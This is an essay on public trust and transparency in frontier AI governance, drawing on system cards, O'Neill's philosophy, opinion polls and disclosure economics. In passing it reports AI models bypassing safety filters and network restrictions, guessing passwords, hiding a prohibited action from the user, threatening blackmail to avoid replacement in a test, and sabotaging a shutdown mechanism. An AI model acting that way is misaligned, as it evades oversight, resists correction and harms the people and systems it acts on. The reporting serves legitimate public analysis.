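# Public trust and transparency in the governance of frontier AI

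## What do trust and transparency mean when a company builds frontier AI?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one, as are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models, and their own safety policies treat the same models as possible aids to biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They therefore ask the public to believe that each new model can do more than the last, that the company is keeping the danger low, and that it is being open about both. The governance of frontier AI is the mix of laws, company policies and outside checks that should give people grounds to believe or reject these claims.

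In this setting, trust is the willingness to rely on someone without being able to fully check their conduct. Trustworthiness is being competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anyone believes it. Transparency is a looser term that covers publishing test results, letting outside evaluators examine a model before release, and telling a user that a filter has just been triggered. A company may do a lot of one of these and none of another. More transparency does not necessarily produce more trust, and more trust is not necessarily good.

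### What an outsider can know about one release

Claude Opus 5 is a convenient example because it was a fairly routine release. Anthropic released it in July 2026 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, and judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company already offered to the public. Anthropic also published a system card, the document a developer releases with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long.

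Anthropic knew Opus 5 long before anyone outside the company did. Companies use frontier models internally for months before release, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary on these unreleased systems, describes their dangers as invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors. Some pilot customers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early versions of Opus 5, so that description doesn't fully fit it, but they saw only part of what Anthropic saw. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Its staff used the model for daily research and engineering, monitored the model's internal traffic, and screened 15 percent of the transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

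The card includes some of what they found, not all of it flattering to the company. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, Opus 5 tried to finish a task by getting around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, by entering a service illegitimately. An early version that had lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A later version fetched a web page using a method its instructions prohibited and did not tell the user.

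Other evidence stays inside the company, most clearly in the case of AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses a danger threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic once used a set of automated research tasks to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be close to the threshold. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer rule this out. The conclusion that Opus 5 falls short now depends mostly on the experience of Anthropic's staff, who did not find the model close to replacing them. A benchmark index gives some support, since it places Opus 5 level with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold. Internal measures of research productivity give some more, but Anthropic publishes only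 limited amounts of this data, "for competitive reasons". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a long review of the card, complained that the company was "going on vibes". The complaint is fair because outsiders cannot test the main evidence for the judgement, though it may well be right.

The gap matters even when a company is trying to be candid. Before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal chat channels and had it compare a near-final draft of the section on Opus 5's behaviour with staff discussions. The review reported no misrepresentation in the findings it covered, but it did report that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5's habit of making confident claims and later retracting them, and omitted problems in how the model directs other AI agents. Anthropic revised the text and published the review, which counts in its favour. But outsiders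 could not have caught the understatement because they lacked the internal records, and the reviewer was itself an Anthropic product.

A person using Opus 5 sees none of this unless they look for it. They see the model's name in a menu, its answers, and occasionally a notice that a different model has taken over.

The card is only part of the record. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them; Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's risk reports each cover all of its models at a given time and argue for an overall level of risk, so the company does not publish a new one with every release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The frameworks differ, with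 nine setting capability thresholds and eight stating conditions under which the company would halt development. The documents also depend on one another. For example, the Opus 5 card refers readers to an assessment of an earlier model for much of the reasoning behind Anthropic's rating of "very low" risk from misaligned behaviour by its models.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) gave reasons to doubt that publishing more, the seemingly obvious remedy for distrust, would work. She was discussing hospitals and schools, but her reasons apply well beyond them.

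She starts from the idea that we need trust because guarantees are never complete. Where we have proof, we do not have to trust anyone. Auditors can check a company's accounts, but then somebody has to trust the auditors, and anyone who checks the auditors has to be trusted in turn. Some trust will therefore go to people who do not deserve it, and the sensible response is to place it carefully.

Placing trust carefully requires evidence about the other party, so O'Neill separates trust from trustworthiness. A company cannot directly produce public trust, but it can be trustworthy and supply evidence of that. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that opinion polls are a poor guide to trustworthiness because they record attitudes, which can ignore the evidence. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents who mistrusted the vaccine against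 measles, mumps and rubella exposed their children to measles. A poll could have recorded both attitudes accurately without showing who deserved trust. Surveys about AI developers have the same limit, since a low score shows suspicion but not whether it is justified. Evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to collect, because anyone who means to deceive has to hide that intention.

O'Neill said in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." People should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else. To do this, they usually need to judge a particular claim or commitment rather than a whole institution. In the case of Opus 5, someone might ask whether the model really falls short of the research threshold, or whether Anthropic really tells users when a weaker model has answered. Anthropic makes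 both assurances, but the evidence for them is very different. Users can at least watch for the notice, but for the threshold claim, outsiders cannot repeat the staff's experience of working with the model before release.

O'Neill's complaint about transparency follows from this. Deception destroys trust, but publication ends only secrecy, and a person can keep secrets without deceiving anyone, as a doctor does with a patient's records. She thought publicity might even make people less honest, because those who know that everyone will read their words "may massage the truth" or retreat into bland phrases. Publishing a lot of material that readers cannot assess also does not help them judge. Her example in the 2009 lecture is the medical consent form. The rules require doctors to give patients paperwork that many of them cannot understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability,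 but the patient may end up trusting the doctor less than after a short, honest explanation.

System cards are open to the same complaint. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by an experienced reader of such documents, admits that the reviewer skipped parts of it. A citizen who wants to know whether the model is safe is unlikely to find the answer there.

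O'Neill's argument is weak where it relies on the observation that reported trust fell as institutions became more open. In the same lectures, she doubts that people really trust less and suggests that they may only be telling pollsters so. Even if the decline is real, it could have other causes. The stronger part of her argument doesn't depend on this trend. Information helps people judge only if they can check it, or if someone they have reason to rely on can check it for them. The second possibility matters a great deal for AI, because few lay readers will ever evaluate a virology benchmark, but specialists can. Specialists have the central role in O'Neill's remedy, which she calls intelligent accountability and in which independent people with enough time and experience assess the evidence and report on it. They can do this only with evidence that the company lets them see.

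### Who the disclosures are for

Most of the public never chose to rely on a frontier developer. O'Neill noted that people's actions are good evidence of trust only when they could have acted otherwise, and that nobody can opt out of a public harm. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still suffer from a cyberattack that an AI model made easier. For such a person, a useful disclosure is a brief account of the main dangers and who has checked them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a summary that points to a full system card, partly provides this, though readers still have to know that a "Pareto improvement" is a gain on one measure without a loss on another.

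Paying users can leave, and they have more practical questions, such as which model answered, whether a filter blocked the request, and who pays if it did. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company bills certain blocked requests, even when Claude has produced no output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This may reassure an official worried about such attacks, but a biologist whose harmless question was blocked is more likely to resent the charge.

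Outside researchers want companies to disclose their methods, failures and corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated log of changes, which the company used six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Researchers would see this as ordinary caution, but a nervous customer could take it for a retreat.

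Governments can ask for information that nobody else gets. Anyone can read a public disclosure, while a confidential disclosure goes to a regulator or evaluator who agrees to restrict its circulation. Some material is kept confidential for good reasons. Anthropic, when it had Mythos 5 review its draft, listed competitively sensitive information and pointers to ways of misusing the model among the things it did not want to publish. Deciding what to make public is not always easy. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5, given a foothold in a simulated company network with weak security and no active defenders, completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, and Anthropic published the result. A security official can use that figure for planning, but other readers may only find it frightening. O'Neill warned against the easy solution of giving professionals an audit and everyone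 else public relations.

### Openness about a policy and notice in a case

Users meet these questions most directly through classifiers, automated filters that decide whether a request falls into a restricted category. The classifier that guards Opus 5 against use in cyberattacks has two stages. A probe, which reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic. A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. In a refusal, by contrast, the model itself declines to help. Developers commonly use both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar layering of trained refusals and classifiers, with further detection after the event.

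A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier wrongly flags, such as a programmer's request for help patching a known security hole. Anthropic reports that the Opus 5 classifier blocks purely defensive work far less often than the Fable 5 classifier does. But Anthropic knowingly accepts some false positives. Opus 5 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the classifier blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers want it more often than defenders do. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

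After a block, the system either ends the conversation or falls back, passing the request to a weaker model. If it also tells the user, this is called a visible fallback. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, which behaves slightly worse on several of Anthropic's tests of conduct, so the full system scores a little lower on them than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still considers the full system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

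When the model switches, users see a notice and a label on the answer identifying the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's help page for its Fable models. Opus 5 users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses instead of switching models, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Programmers who build on Fable 5 can also see which classifier blocked the request, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

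All of this is individual notice, which tells a person that a safeguard has just acted on their request. A company can also be open about its policy, telling everyone that a safeguard exists and roughly what it covers, without notifying people when it acts on their requests. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026, when it announced in the first system card for Fable 5 a safeguard that would "not be visible to the user", wording preserved in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. Two days later, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reported.

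A published policy lets researchers and officials argue about whether the rule is a good one, but it does not help a user work out whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or from a filter. Telling the user when a filter has intervened does help, and it comes close to what O'Neill asked for: specific information from an identifiable source, which the recipient can follow up by rephrasing the request, complaining or going to another company. However, Anthropic's classifiers check whatever the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user may get a notice about text they never typed. A user who gets no notice still has to trust the company that no filter intervened.

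## How much do people trust AI developers, and whom would they trust to oversee them?

Americans do not trust AI developers much. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 American adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, about two weeks after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. According to its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45 percent had no trust at all in "the leaders of AI companies", 29 percent had "not so much", 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot.

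Numbers like these depend on how pollsters word the question and find respondents, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42 percent said good while 57 percent said bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figures varied a lot with the wording, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

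Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. Those panels can give very inaccurate results. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the same question to its random sample.

### Companies and executives by name

Most polls ask about AI companies or their leaders as a group. Results for named people and firms are harder to interpret because many respondents have never heard of them. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that, in a survey from 1 to 5 October, 83 percent of Americans did not know Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 65 percent did not know Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Six percent viewed Amodei favourably and 12 percent unfavourably, compared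 with 13 and 22 percent for Altman and 36 and 56 percent for Elon Musk, who is much better known. Amodei's net rating of minus 6 looks mild only because so few people rated him, and two-thirds of those who did viewed him unfavourably.

CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine AI leaders to handle AI responsibly. About 75 percent distrusted Amodei and about 70 percent distrusted Altman and Musk, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Unless young adults know Amodei far better than other Americans do, many of them were judging AI executives in general.

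Many people also know little about the AI companies. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, 74 percent had heard of OpenAI and 47 percent of Anthropic, compared with at least 92 percent for each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) asked respondents whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies. Most had little to say because they could not tell the companies apart.

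Results for individual companies conflict. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy Veleonis, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters on which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10 percent, while 59 percent chose none or were unsure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI all had net favourability ratings between -20 and -42 points. In the same month, Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the hundred most visible brands in the Axios Harris poll. Reputation and favourability are different measures, and neither is good evidence that the wider public has noticed differences in how developers behave.

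### Other countries

Americans are more suspicious of AI than most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, carried out between 21 March and 4 April 2025. In that survey, 52 percent agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and 59 percent agreed that such products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier. At least 11 percent must have agreed with both statements.

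These statements are about products, most of which do not come from frontier developers. A statement from Ipsos, that companies using AI can be trusted to protect personal data, is slightly more relevant, and 48 percent agreed with it.

Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54 percent did, ranging from 31 percent in the United States to 81 percent in Singapore. Pew asked the same spring about regulating AI "effectively", and 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to do so while 47 percent did not. Both US figures are low, but the 13-point gap between two reputable surveys is a reason not to rely much on either alone.

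Pew also asked people in 25 countries about foreign regulators. Across those countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Among Americans, 43 percent trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own government. These results are a problem for anyone who hopes that a national regulator can vouch for frontier AI. The US government is best placed to inspect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because they are American companies, but trust in it is limited at home and abroad.

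### Who should oversee developers?

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 percent of Americans polled supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. But the question did not specify who would set the standards, and people no longer agree when they have to choose someone.

Three polls show this. Fox News reported one in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public wants from large companies, reported another in *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*. The third is the CNBC and Generation Lab poll of young adults.

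| Poll | Respondents | Preferred overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
| Just Capital, 18 August 2026 | 1,000 adults, non-probability online sample | Federal agency like the FDA 23%, industry coalition 18%, international board of industry experts 13%, industry association overseen by Congress 11%, not sure 20% |
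| CNBC and Generation Lab, reported by unwire.hk in August 2026 | 1,088 adults aged 18–34 | Federal government 40%, independent expert body 36%, no regulation 8% |

Just Capital says that 23 percent of daily AI users chose an agency like the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States. But 29 percent of daily users chose an industry coalition, so the agency can only have come first among adults as a whole.

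No overseer has a majority in any of these polls, partly because longer lists of options split the vote further. In the Fox poll, a combined 61 percent of respondents chose some part of government, whether the states, Congress or the president. The 28 percent who chose the industry is still surprising given the Quinnipiac result on company leaders. Perhaps some people think only the companies understand the technology well enough to police it, or they trust politicians even less.

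There is good evidence for the second possibility. In the Veleonis poll, 58 percent wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83 percent did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. In a May poll reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of adults thought that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. Many people also distrust both parties on AI. The share who trusted neither was 49 percent in the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, and about 4 in 10 in an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Navigator Research found that 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration. But AI is a newer issue than immigration, so some of these people may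 not have made up their minds.

People who doubt both AI companies and government tend to want both involved in managing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that Americans did not expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and government to share the job.

### Would a slowdown raise trust?

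Just Capital also found that 72 percent of its sample supported pausing or slowing AI development so that companies could evaluate each model more carefully, and 55 percent said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Among people who use AI every day, 78 percent supported a pause or slowdown, and 72 percent said a slowdown would increase their trust.

Many people support slowing or pausing AI development, but the share varies with the options a poll offers. When Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, and 47 percent preferred to slow down, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. AP-NORC asked only about speed, and 64 percent answered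 "too fast". Just Capital's 72 percent combines support for pausing and slowing, and the poll's wording gave an attractive reason for both.

The 55 percent is weaker evidence because people were predicting how they would feel after a slowdown, and people are often poor at such predictions. They would also learn about a real slowdown from news reports and company announcements, which they may not believe. At least 17 percent of adults supported a slowdown without saying that it would raise their trust, so some people evidently want one for other reasons. The figures were higher among daily users, but they may have firmer opinions about AI in general, since they were also more likely to call Chinese competition a major problem if development paused (46 percent against 33).

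The September calls for a slowdown provide only a rough check, since calling for a slowdown is different from carrying one out. Navigator Research found that favourable opinion of AI rose from 42 to 46 percent between September and October, while unfavourable opinion fell from 51 to 45 percent. Quinnipiac found little change between March and late September in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Neither question measures trust in developers.

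### Using what you do not trust

People's use of AI seems to contradict what they say about trusting it. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that 51 percent of Americans used AI for research, up from 37 percent in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The share who trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always barely changed, at 21 percent. Laughlin (2026) found a similar gap in Morning Consult's consumer tracking in *AI Trust Report 2026*. Trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and then fell, while use kept growing.

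This would be a contradiction only if using a chatbot meant trusting its maker. Someone who checks a chatbot's summary is relying on it very little. Others may have no real choice, because their employer expects them to use the tool, and O'Neill's point about actions as evidence of trust applies to them. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI also includes, found that 58 percent of employees used AI at work fairly regularly and 53 percent trusted it for work. The questions were about using a tool for a task, not about whether a developer would report a dangerous flaw in its next model.

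Satisfaction with a product is also different from trust in the company behind it. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026) reports YouGov net satisfaction scores of 56.2 for Claude, 46.5 for Gemini and 46.0 for ChatGPT among current and former UK users surveyed between March and July 2026. Yet 59 percent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies in a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Daily users were the only group with more positive views (41 percent) than negative ones (34 percent), while 76 percent of non-users had an unfavourable opinion. YouGov concluded that people who use AI more are more likely to think well of its makers. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid using it. In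 either case, customers who find that Claude writes good code learn little about whether Anthropic's risk assessments are sound.

### Why is trust so low?

In August 2026, Amodei attributed public distrust of AI to a wider lack of faith in business, the state and technology firms, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted. He said the public expects people like him to be "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought this distrust went back decades and that AI was only the latest example, and he rejected the idea that warnings from AI leaders like him were the main cause. He did not expect marketing to help. He thought that "actually curing cancer" would win people back, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

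The timing of the polls partly supports his view on warnings. In July 2023, well before the alarms of 2026, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 percent did not trust tech executives to regulate AI and 72 percent preferred to slow its development. Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, the same share as in June 2026. But AI leaders' earlier warnings may still have contributed to these views, since several of them had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023.

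The evidence for the claim about general distrust is weaker. If people disliked AI companies only because they resent big business or technology, AI companies should score about the same as other large firms. In the British poll, 50 percent had an unfavourable view of Big Tech, nine points fewer than for AI companies, and 52 percent had an unfavourable view of arms manufacturers. In the Veleonis poll, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net rating of plus 20, and Google is also a frontier developer. AI companies are still not at the bottom, as YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* places tobacco and gambling firms far lower. General distrust probably explains some of the hostility, but something about AI companies adds to it.

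In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), TechCrunch editor Russell Brandom argued that people's past experience of social media makes them unwilling to let the same executives remake society with AI. This fits Mark Zuckerberg's very poor ratings and the 64 percent of Britons with an unfavourable view of social media companies. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, since the company has never run a social network, though voters who cannot tell AI companies apart may not make that distinction.

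A simpler explanation is that people think the companies' interests conflict with their own. In CBS News' May poll, big majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers, though smaller majorities also thought they wanted medical and scientific advances. The Decoder reported that only 5 percent of Quinnipiac's March respondents thought the organisations leading AI development represented their interests. The October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post also fits this explanation, since 50 percent called AI good for them personally even though 57 percent called it bad for society. If this is the main cause, curing cancer would help but not be enough, because people would still want to know who loses their job and who gets the money.

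Well-informed critics have a version of this worry. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) described an investor, Gavin Baker, who believed that Amodei was sincere in proposing regulation and also thought the rules would benefit Anthropic's business. Olson also noted that sceptics would not accept METR as an independent evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such critics already accept that the people involved are honest, so further proof of sincerity will not win them over.

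### Genetically modified food, vaccines and nuclear power

An essay in IPS Journal argues that public trust in a technology depends on trust in the institutions that sell and regulate it, citing three other technologies that lost public confidence. The share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 37 percent by 2014 and 27 percent by 2020, although about 88 percent of surveyed scientists considered it safe. The share of Americans calling vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, public opposition led Germany to close all its nuclear plants.

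The comparison holds in one respect: most people can't check a vaccine trial or a frontier model themselves, so they have to judge the institutions instead. But the vaccine figures are weak evidence of distrust, because people may also care less about vaccination when they no longer see the diseases it prevents.

The comparison fails because experts do not agree that frontier AI is safe to any degree comparable with modified food, which a large majority of scientists considered safe when most of the public did not. Some of the strongest warnings about frontier AI come from the people building it. AI experts are more optimistic than the public on some matters. In Stanford HAI's figures, 73 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23 percent of US adults, but this is a forecast about benefits, not safety. A person who distrusts AI developers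 is therefore not ignoring a scientific consensus, unlike someone who refuses a well-tested vaccine.

Distrust of AI has grown alongside its use, and Navigator Research found that 56 percent of Americans use it every week. By contrast, someone who distrusts a vaccine can refuse it, and European countries considered banning genetically modified crops.

Nuclear power is the closest match, because people can oppose the buildings while using the product. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 72 percent opposed a new data centre in their own community. The German closures followed an accident in another country, at a plant that German companies did not run. If AI goes the same way, one developer's disaster could hurt more careful developers too, especially when so few people can tell the companies apart.

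IPS Journal's broader claim, that trust in government makes people more open to AI, has mixed support. The essay contrasts the United States, where 39 percent trust the government to do what is right, with countries more enthusiastic about AI, such as South Korea and Sweden, where at least half do. Southeast Asia also fits the pattern, with high optimism and high trust in government. But Ipsos found that only 46 percent of people in both South Korea and Sweden trust their government to regulate AI, which is above the American figure but below the 30-country average. These comparisons also don't establish whether trust leads to openness or the reverse, since people who expect to gain from AI may be more willing to trust the officials in charge of it.

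## Does disclosing risks and failures make people trust a developer more?

In theory, keeping quiet should not protect a company's reputation. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. If buyers know that a seller is withholding information about a product, they should suspect that the information is bad. Developers with anything good to report would then publish it, even if no law required them to.

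### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose that three developers have risk levels of 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own level. Customers prefer safer developers and know that the three levels exist, but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes anything, customers assume the average, 2, for all three. This makes the safest developer look riskier than it is, so it publishes its 1. Customers now know that the two silent developers must be a 2 and a 3, and assume 2.5 for each. The middle developer can then look safer by publishing its 2. Only the riskiest developer is still silent, so customers can work out that its level is 3. Economists call this process unravelling.

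The argument holds only if customers can check what a developer publishes. If they cannot, the riskiest developer can also announce a 1, so customers have no reason to believe anyone and the safest developer gains nothing by telling the truth. Customers cannot check some of the most important claims about frontier models, including Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 cannot replace its researchers.

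The argument also requires that silence have no innocent explanation. Publishing can take staff time, help competitors or produce bad headlines. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as looking 0.6 of a level riskier, the safest developer still publishes, because looking like a 1 instead of a 2 is worth more than that. The middle developer would gain only 0.5, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the riskiest. Something similar happened in spring 2025. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a shorter document similar to a system card, weeks after releasing the model, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier one. Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini before release. A customer could explain either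 company's silence by haste or a narrow reading of the rules just as well as by an attempt to hide something.

Finally, customers have to notice the silence. If half of them never ask who has published and assume a 2 for any silent developer, the riskiest developer looks like a 2.5 on average instead of a 3, so it benefits from staying silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this weakness in a laboratory game. One player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to act. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the informed players correctly predicted how the others would react, so those who kept quiet had good reason to expect it to work. Writing about this research,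 VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". People who judge AI developers rarely get the feedback that helped in the laboratory, because they seldom learn what a silent company was hiding.

The three developers in the example know their own risk, but a real frontier AI developer may not. Anthropic found out in July 2026 about break-ins that its models had committed in April, and only because it went looking. A company also has a reason not to look if it expects to suffer for publishing bad news.

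Unravelling also depends on what people assume when a developer discloses nothing. In the example, they assume average danger, so any developer that is safer than average gains by publishing. But if nobody has imagined a kind of failure, people assume it has not happened, and a developer that reports even a mild case looks worse than before. Unravelling is therefore least likely for new and surprising failures, which are the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

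### Experiments on openness and trust

The best-known experiment on how much a system should explain about itself grew out of a grading dispute. A Stanford professor named Nass used an algorithm to raise the marks of students whose teaching assistants graded harshly. When students complained, he emailed the class a full explanation, but they complained more, some of them more angrily, according to The Living Library.

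In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec, who had been a student in that class, tested what had gone wrong by varying how much students learned about an algorithm that adjusted the grades they gave one another. According to WARC, the experiment involved 103 students who submitted essays on the online course platform Coursera. One group got little information, a second also got a paragraph explaining the grading process, and a third got the paragraph, the raw scores from their peers and the exact adjustment to each score.

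Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were given the explanatory paragraph. Also giving them the raw scores and adjustments removed that benefit. Among students who got about the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust.

If this holds for AI developers, openness matters mainly to people who have just had a bad surprise, and a short account of what happened will help them more than a lot of data. But the experiment was small, with 103 students split into three groups of about 34, and only some of the students in each group were disappointed. It also can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its content. The raw scores may have given disappointed students something new to dispute, in which case a long but reassuring explanation might have done no harm.

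Disclosure can reduce trust even when nothing has gone wrong. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. A company deciding whether to admit a failure faces a similar choice, though the experiments tested disclosure of a practice that people may find slightly improper, not of a danger to others.

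Research on governments is not much more encouraging. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in both countries. This fits O'Neill's doubts that publishing information cures distrust, and the experiments are better evidence for those doubts than a trend in polls.

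No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how a frontier developer's own safety disclosures affect trust in that developer. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the company's account of an incident, a journalist's exposé of the same incident, or nothing about it, and then ask how much they trust the company and its competitors. For now, the evidence about AI developers comes from real cases, in which many things changed at once.

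### Blackmail in a test of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one test it described, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company with access to the company's emails. The model learned from them that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and they designed the scenario so that its only options were to accept being shut down or try manipulation. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair. In another test, it reported to the authorities that someone was using it unethically.

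Anthropic published these results voluntarily at launch, and it released the model under stricter safety measures than any of its earlier models. The headlines were about scheming and blackmail. Goldman describes a strong backlash on social media, especially over the model's readiness to inform on its users, and some critics pointed out that the results made people distrust both the model and Anthropic. Many readers heard about the blackmail but not about the artificial set-up, which made the result easy to misread.

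Before the launch, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that the company wanted to put pressure on other developers to become safer. Goldman worried that the backlash would instead lead them to disclose less. Her fear was reasonable, but her examples do not support it, since Google's late model card and OpenAI's missing one both predate the Opus 4 launch. Anthropic itself has continued to publish similar findings about newer models since the backlash, including one about an early version of Opus 5 that guessed passwords.

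Saying less does not always keep failures hidden, at least once a model is public. In the same month, the firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Palisade could discover this because it had access to o3, which it would not have had if OpenAI had still been using the model only internally.

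Goldman also quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said the people who need this information are specialists like him, a small minority. The Opus 4 card was useful to them regardless of how the headlines affected Anthropic's reputation.

### Models that broke into real companies

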